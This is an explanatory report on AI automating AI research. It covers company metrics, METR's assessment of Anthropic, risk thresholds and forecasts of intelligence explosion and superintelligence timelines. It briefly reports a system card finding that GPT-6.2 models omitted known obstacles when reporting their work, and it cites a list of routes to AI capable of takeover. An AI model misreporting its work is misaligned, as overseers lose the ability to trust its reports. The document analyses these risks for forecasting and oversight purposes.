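Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited this or Anthropic's other figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public. Engineers still direct and review the work. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but its *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

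In an internal Anthropic test on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. This success rate is a closer measure of what the AI can do than the share of code it writes. It also matters more for full automation, because a vaguely described task leaves the AI to work out what the engineer wanted.

In the other test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview raised it about 52-fold in April 2026. Gains of that size are not possible on code that is already efficient.

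### Research that AI leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading work when it needs only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends on the models' ratings as well as on the definition of "leading".

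A rise from 1% to 26% in six months can happen without AI replacing people. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects and AI leads one of them. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) then become so cheap to use that the staff start another 34 projects, all led by AI, that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. AI now leads 35 of 134 projects, or 26%, and people still lead the same 99. How far this applies to Anthropic depends on how it weights small pieces of work against large ones.

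The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation holds only if the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the first quarter was, or if AI improves fast enough to make up the difference.

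### Research tasks that AI finishes by itself

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. It sorts the tasks by how long OpenAI estimates they would take a person.

| Time the task would take a person | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

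In October, agents completed the longer tasks more reliably than they had completed the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

A success rate near one half is useful to a researcher who checks the results, but it is far too low for research without people. Suppose a project has ten steps of about three hours each, all of which must succeed. An agent that succeeds at each step 46% of the time, with nobody to correct it, would complete the project about once in 2,400 attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed in about a third of attempts. The example exaggerates the problem because real agents notice some of their failures and try again. It also assumes that failures are independent, although some projects are easier than others. But it shows why people can remain necessary throughout a project even when agents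 complete half of the steps.

Success rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The lowest rates matter most for full automation. The average over all tasks could keep rising because agents had become nearly perfect at monitoring, even if engineers still wrote most of the code for running finished models. OpenAI concludes that humans are "still central to AI development".

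In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern probably works under human direction, which would explain how it can do such tasks when agents working alone have a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it is "making strong progress" towards it.

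At the prices that outside customers pay, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day to run agents in October, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, more than twice as much as a month earlier. Some of this computing may achieve little.

OpenAI got a better idea of the benefit by asking researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, each person must be about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). That is a substantial labour uplift, but much smaller than the one Anthropic's staff report. The estimate may be too low, since some researchers may have imagined falling back on older agents rather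 than having none.

Choosing what to investigate and judging whether an answer is good are harder to test than coding. Kirgis and colleagues tried to test these skills from outside the AI companies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

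Two papers are a small sample, authors may be unusually hard to satisfy when the research question is their own, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the agents failed as one would expect if AI were automating coding faster than research taste. A laboratory with such agents would resemble the one in which AI builds and runs every experiment but people choose which experiments to run.

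To work without people, AI systems must also report honestly on what they have done. According to the system card (safety documentation) for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such omissions add to the checking that people have to do.

Tests that AI systems can't easily pass are also getting harder to design. Benzinga (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate". Once models pass nearly every task in a test, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving. METR has the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D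 are also getting harder to measure. A saturated test shows that AI can do the tasks in it, but not how close AI is to doing tasks that no test covers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a company's pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was about to stop it.

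The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, which they used mainly to analyse data.

According to the passages thezvi quotes from the assessment, METR had unusually broad access to information at Anthropic. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. It also saw staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI had done autonomously. It interviewed about 15 employees and often met two researchers who, it believes, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. The interviews excluded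 some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

#### The pace of progress

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR describes as roughly two years of historical progress in one.

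The assessment covers three recent internal models that outsiders have never used, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. With public models alone, thezvi adds, one could still argue that there had been a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change of pace. A single jump would not show that progress was speeding up, so the evidence for a speed-up depends partly on internal results that outsiders cannot check.

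The result also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). When METR includes models from other developers, the figure falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its recent gain is only catching up. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress.

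The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one method, not the uncertainty from these choices. METR's overall judgement, which allows for more uncertainty, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not all agree.

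All these figures concern "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated. This seriously limits what the figures show about full automation, because people still do some messy tasks, including deciding which research question to pursue.

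#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has used more compute each year, but steady growth in compute would produce steady progress, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which would mean AI's share has grown since then.

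If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times (2 divided by 1.2) as fast as it would be without AI. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other estimates, assuming 80% throughout. The calculation leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace compared with having no help from AI |
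|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Overall judgement | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |

The last column is only as reliable as the 80% figure, which METR did not measure directly because a company can't rerun the year without AI to see how fast it would have gone. Instead, METR had to rule out other explanations and then ask whether the people who used AI thought it had helped enough.

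The Indian Express reports that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR says such reports are hard to interpret.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why even the earlier claim of a fourfold uplift is hard to believe. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would do as well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. Someone who says "12 times" may be thinking of the tasks that AI does well, or counting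 work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

Even a real twelvefold uplift would be less than the roughly nineteenfold uplift that the earlier calculation requires for an acceleration factor of 1.7. The same calculation implies that it would make overall progress about 1.5 times faster, which is still within METR's range. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace, which is a weaker claim than saying they show that it did.

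#### What AI still cannot do alone

Most of the acceleration that METR found comes from AI assisting people. Employees told METR that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far, though METR saw some signs that these contributions would soon matter more. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

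Anthropic may therefore have doubled its pace without meeting the condition for an intelligence explosion. It could speed up further before meeting that condition, since better assistants would help even if people still made the final decisions. METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, training data, or computing power for training and experiments that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

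The findings seem to have surprised METR, whose team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

#### The redactions

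Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to say where its findings depended on redacted evidence, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

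McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

Readers therefore have to take part of the assessment on trust. The hidden evidence could make the case stronger, as thezvi thinks METR is implying. But METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders can examine the benchmark results best, and on their own these are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling.

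### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to watching for dangerous levels of research automation. Their thresholds differ, but each company's first threshold is below full automation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement as one of three areas in which the company tracks the risk of severe harm, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. In the framework's second version, from 2025, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research, and only this threshold corresponds to the condition in the intelligence-explosion hypothesis.

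OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. The later GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High and GPT-6.2 Sol as below it. OpenAI describes Astra as the first model it has deployed externally that meets the threshold, so an internal model may have met it earlier. The rating fits OpenAI's data on research tasks, because agents that finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks are valuable assistants to researchers but cannot replace them.

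Anthropic reaches its threshold when AI-assisted research doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR describes it as an early-warning threshold.

In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

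By August, Anthropic was discussing that kind of acceleration directly. The public version of its next Risk Report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a less definite private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was only slightly under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

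METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the November assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have crossed it already.

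Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR's estimate of a doubling puts it right at the threshold if the baseline is the pace of earlier years. Benzinga, however, says the August report compares the actual speed of the research with its speed without AI. On METR's central estimates, that ratio is only about 1.7. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, progress would have to run at about 2.7 times its earlier pace for AI to have doubled it. METR's uncertainty is wide enough that AI may or may not have done so.

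Anthropic changed its position within days of the assessment. It amended its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed a second amendment, which Zinner quotes, saying it had determined that it met the threshold. It cited the general speed of its progress and the abilities it expects of future models, not the measured abilities of its present ones.

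The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic's determination is therefore partly a forecast that its next models could still prove wrong.

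## How forecasts get from an automation date to a superintelligence date

A forecaster who expects full automation of AI research in 2028 needs two more estimates to date superintelligence: the chance that automation sets off an intelligence explosion, and the lag from full automation to superintelligence. Many forecasters publish only the final date, so two of them can agree on it despite making very different estimates, or disagree without knowing which estimate they differ on.

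### The arithmetic

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster assigns a 55% chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion follows. Superintelligence arrives one year after automation if there is an explosion, and five years after if there isn't.

Superintelligence then arrives by the end of 2029 only if automation comes by the end of 2028 and an explosion follows, which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.5, or 27.5%. Without an explosion, superintelligence by that date would have required automation by the end of 2024, which did not happen.

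| | Automation by end of 2028 | Explosion | Superintelligence by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 55% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Automation less likely by then | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Explosion more likely | 55% | 90% | 49.5% |

More generally, let F(t) be the chance of full automation by the end of year t, and p the chance of an explosion. The chance of superintelligence by the end of year t is

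p × F(t − 1) + (1 − p) × F(t − 5).

The chance of an explosion matters most for early dates. Suppose the same forecaster gives automation a 75% chance by the end of 2032. Her chance of superintelligence by the end of 2033 is then 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 55%, or 65%. Raising the chance of an explosion from 50% to 90% increases that to 73%. This gain of 8 percentage points is smaller than the 22 points for 2029 because the slow path has had more time to finish by 2033.

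If automation by the end of 2028 has even odds, and so does an explosion afterwards, the formula gives a 25% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029. A common mistake is to add one year to the median automation date and call the end of 2029 the median date for superintelligence.

A real forecaster would have to let the estimates depend on one another. For example, Forethought thinks an explosion is more likely if automation comes soon, so p, the probability of an explosion, should be lower for late automation dates.

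The lag between full automation and superintelligence is the distance between them, measured in years of progress at the recent pace, divided by how many times faster progress becomes. If the distance is five years and progress becomes five times faster, the lag is one year. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gave about a 60% chance of at least three years' progress in one year and about a 20% chance of at least ten. So the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of full automation is between about 20% and 60% if the distance is five years, and about 20% if it is ten. Nobody has measured the distance, because it depends on how capable the first systems that automate AI research will be at everything else, which is unknown.

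### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts that date automation and superintelligence separately. The first, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which the intelligence explosion starts in early 2027 with AI systems that need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. They are superintelligent by roughly the end of that year, so the lag is under a year.

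The story is based on a numerical forecast of "takeoff", the forecasters' word for the period between automation and superintelligence. For each step between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided by how much AI would be speeding up progress at that point. As a made-up example, a step that would take people eight years would take six months if AI made progress sixteen times faster. Both the human times and the speed-ups are guesses, and an error in either changes the predicted length of takeoff in proportion.

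A fixed supply of chips reduces the speed-up. *AI 2027* accounts for this by attributing about half of AI progress since 2020 to better algorithms. On that view, if algorithms improve ten times faster while computing power stays constant, AI as a whole improves about five times faster. Whether algorithms could improve ten times faster without more chips is uncertain, as the dispute over near-frontier experiments showed.

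Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that everything would happen in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can differ widely when a forecast has a long tail. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median after 2029.

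### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the simulation that replaced the group's earlier calculations in December 2025. Each run draws a set of assumptions and follows AI through the automation of coding, the automation of research taste and any intelligence explosion that follows. Each run therefore has its own automation date and lag. The forecasters then adjust the results for whatever they think the model leaves out.

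The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less *before* full automation. This assumption later caused problems.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC), the coding milestone, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone for cognitive work in general, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

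Both forecasters relied on METR's time horizon, which measures the longest tasks AI can complete at a given success rate by how long they take skilled humans. They now thought this horizon doubled every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

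Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon is enough. They added two other ways to forecast the Automated Coder's arrival. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to the level they guess the company would have with an Automated Coder. They prefer the other, which extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

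In its simplest form, the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present uplift. It is September 2027 with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, and spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible figure.

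The full model allows the doubling time to shrink as coding approaches full automation. The forecasters' final dates for the Automated Coder were these:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

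Lifland and Kokotajlo agree closely on the earliest plausible date but differ by forty years on the latest. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo was more confident because the three methods agreed. But he chose the assumptions for all three, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

The lag changed too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* simulates, for the first time, the training of each new leading model, and the wait for training makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland then shortened his lags again, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Halstead made two corrections to the time from AC to TED-AI. He gave each run a maximum length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit, which leaves at most a 50% chance that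 this stage takes more than five years. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case real research has unavoidable sequential steps that no one has modelled. These precautions are sensible, but they show how much of the lag comes from the forecaster's judgement rather than the simulation.

### The update of 10 November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared less than three months later. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the 1.7-fold speed-up they drew from it five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August they had judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, though that comparison covered many measures and the November one covers only AI's contribution to research speed.

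All of the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the milestone for AI research, to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post of his that thezvi quotes. Because an SAR must also pass the test for automated coding (AC), Lifland's AC date must have moved earlier by about two years or more in a single update.

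Lifland and colleagues reached the new date by several methods:

| Method | What it assumes | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration | July 2027 or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
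| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per index point | Each extra point of capability helps research more than the last, and this effect keeps growing steadily | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software explosion happens and reaches superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
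| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

The model's date is later if the filter also requires that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May 2026, because the runs that pass grow more slowly.

The six methods give similar answers, but this is weak confirmation because most of them use data from the same company over the same year. If Anthropic's index scores or staff reports exaggerate its progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Davidson's toy model assumes an explosion, so it gives no independent evidence that one will happen.

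The February date needs the most caution. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', the August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, so the filter would keep fewer than forty runs in a thousand. Those runs have unusual assumptions. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median company researcher in September 2026, which leaves little further to go. The filter also doesn't account for uncertainty in the 1.7 figure. METR's rough range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 to 2.1 times if AI accounts for 80% of the gain.

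#### Why the model had thought it so unlikely

A rough calculation shows why the model predicted so little acceleration. On Kokotajlo's simple assumptions, coding uplift would have been about 2.5 by November. If researchers spend half their time coding and the rest of their work goes no faster, their overall productivity rises by a factor of about 1.4. If we convert this to an acceleration factor in the same way as Anthropic's reported labour uplift, AI progress is only about 5% faster. The real model is more elaborate, but in it too, moderate help with coding can't produce a large acceleration unless AI also helps with something else.

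The missing factor may have been research taste. In August, Halstead had noted that the group did not use research taste to date the Automated Coder, although preliminary tests by P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. The runs that survive the filter have high research taste, which fits this explanation. Lifland and colleagues consider both wrong parameter values and faults in the model's structure, but they call their analysis highly preliminary and reach no firm conclusion.

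The measurement could also be wrong. A result that was very unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt both the model and the result, and METR's 80% share for AI was a guess. Halstead mentioned a rumoured backlog of improvements in the main stage of training that might cause unusually fast progress in 2026. If that explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7 and the August model was less wrong than it seems.

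#### From an AI researcher to an AI expert

Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. Comparing this with their SAR forecast shows how short they think the step from SAR to TED-AI would be. Suppose one of them gives a 70% chance to an SAR by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance to TED-AI by the same date. Then in about 70% of the futures where an SAR arrives by that date, TED-AI does too, and in most of those futures only months would separate the two.

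Besides automated research, the claim therefore requires AI to turn its gains in AI research into expertise in law, medicine and management almost at once, although feedback in those fields is slower. Even TED-AI is less capable than superintelligence.

thezvi agrees that the group moved in the right direction but puts an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would find it surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He accepts a short lag, so his difference with the group is almost entirely about the automation date. He also complains that forecasters should not have needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

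### Patel and Christiano

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automation to fit so much progress into a single year that AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to TED-AI.

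Patel's argument for early automation starts from mathematics, where AI systems went from struggling with school competition problems in 2024 to, by his account, solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, while AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model, which they can find by trying enormous numbers of combinations of known ideas. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

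One weakness in the comparison is that checking a formal proof takes little compute, while the transformer's advantage shows mostly in large training runs. An AI system that proposed a thousand such designs would still need the chips to find out which one worked. Patel's analogy is therefore better evidence that AI will soon do most of the thinking in AI research than that its research ideas will produce results as quickly as its proofs.

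Patel (2026) stood by his date in a follow-up on 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. A reader who uses AI at work every day had written that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, as he had argued for a year and a half.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gives an even shorter timescale. Speaking for himself, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without any slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This requires automation, an explosion and the whole lag to fit into twelve months. If he thought these three conditions were equally likely, each given the ones before, he would have to assign each a probability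 of about 70%.

Christiano does not publish such a breakdown. He says in his lectures (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) that much faster gains are likely within the next year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has begun to automate mathematics. That window is longer than twelve months, so the one-in-three figure seems to describe the fast end of what he expects.

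Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. "Naively" is an important qualifier, because such a date comes from extending a recent trend without considering what might interrupt it. The date is early even among people who worry about AI catastrophe, most of whom, the article reports, still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

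### Where the slower forecasters differ

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that even a 20% chance would justify serious planning.

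Erdil's 20% could mean that he thinks early automation is unlikely but would probably lead to an explosion, or that it is likely but probably wouldn't lead to one. His median of 2040 for "full automation" suggests that he expects automation to be slow, but he seems to mean work in general, including physical work, and AI could automate its own research long before that.

Forecasting panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2047. Both medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, and would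 be later without that assumption.

The panel did not forecast automation and the lag separately, but the two must add up to its date. With a five-year lag and no explosion, AI that arrives in 2050 implies automated research in about 2045. An SAR in 2027 would imply a lag of 23 years. The main disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore probably about when automation happens. It could also be partly about how quickly skill at AI research spreads to other fields, because even one occupation that is hard to automate would delay the panel's milestone.

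Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus are in between. In late July 2026, their combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second date implies automation in late 2031 if the lag from automation to general AI is one year, or in late 2027 if it is five years. A Metaculus forecaster could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's automation date but not expect an intelligence explosion.

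All these milestones fall short of superintelligence, so the panels' dates for superintelligence would be no earlier. Both sets of figures also predate METR's assessment, and the gap may narrow when the forecasters next give estimates.

Recent history counts somewhat against the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Todd's own predictions were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

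That is a good reason to distrust a forecast of slow progress over the next year or two, but a much weaker reason to expect an explosion, because none of the predictions Todd scored could test what happens after full automation. Someone who has underestimated every benchmark since 2025 could still be right that the lag between full automation and superintelligence will be long.

### Superintelligence without an explosion

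The example gave the path without an explosion a five-year lag, but it could be much shorter. In a post that predates the evidence from 2026, Greenblatt and Mallen list ways for a developer to reach AI powerful enough to take over the world without a self-reinforcing software explosion, and without first using AI to multiply the production of chips:

- Ordinary progress in software and hardware happens to be fast enough at the decisive stage.
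- The leading developer buys a much larger share of the chips that factories already make, or that they could make by switching from phone chips and the like.
- A single large discovery opens up a new set of easy improvements, as reasoning models did in 2024.
- Automation gives software progress one big push that does not build on itself.
- Competitors are weak enough, because of secrecy or regulation, that the leader gets there at a modest pace.

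Whether a one-off speedup counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. If automation makes progress five times faster and the pace then stays level, five years of progress still take only one year. Greenblatt and Mallen would not count this as an explosion, because progress does not keep accelerating. Under Chan and colleagues' definition it could be one, because it compresses years of progress into months.

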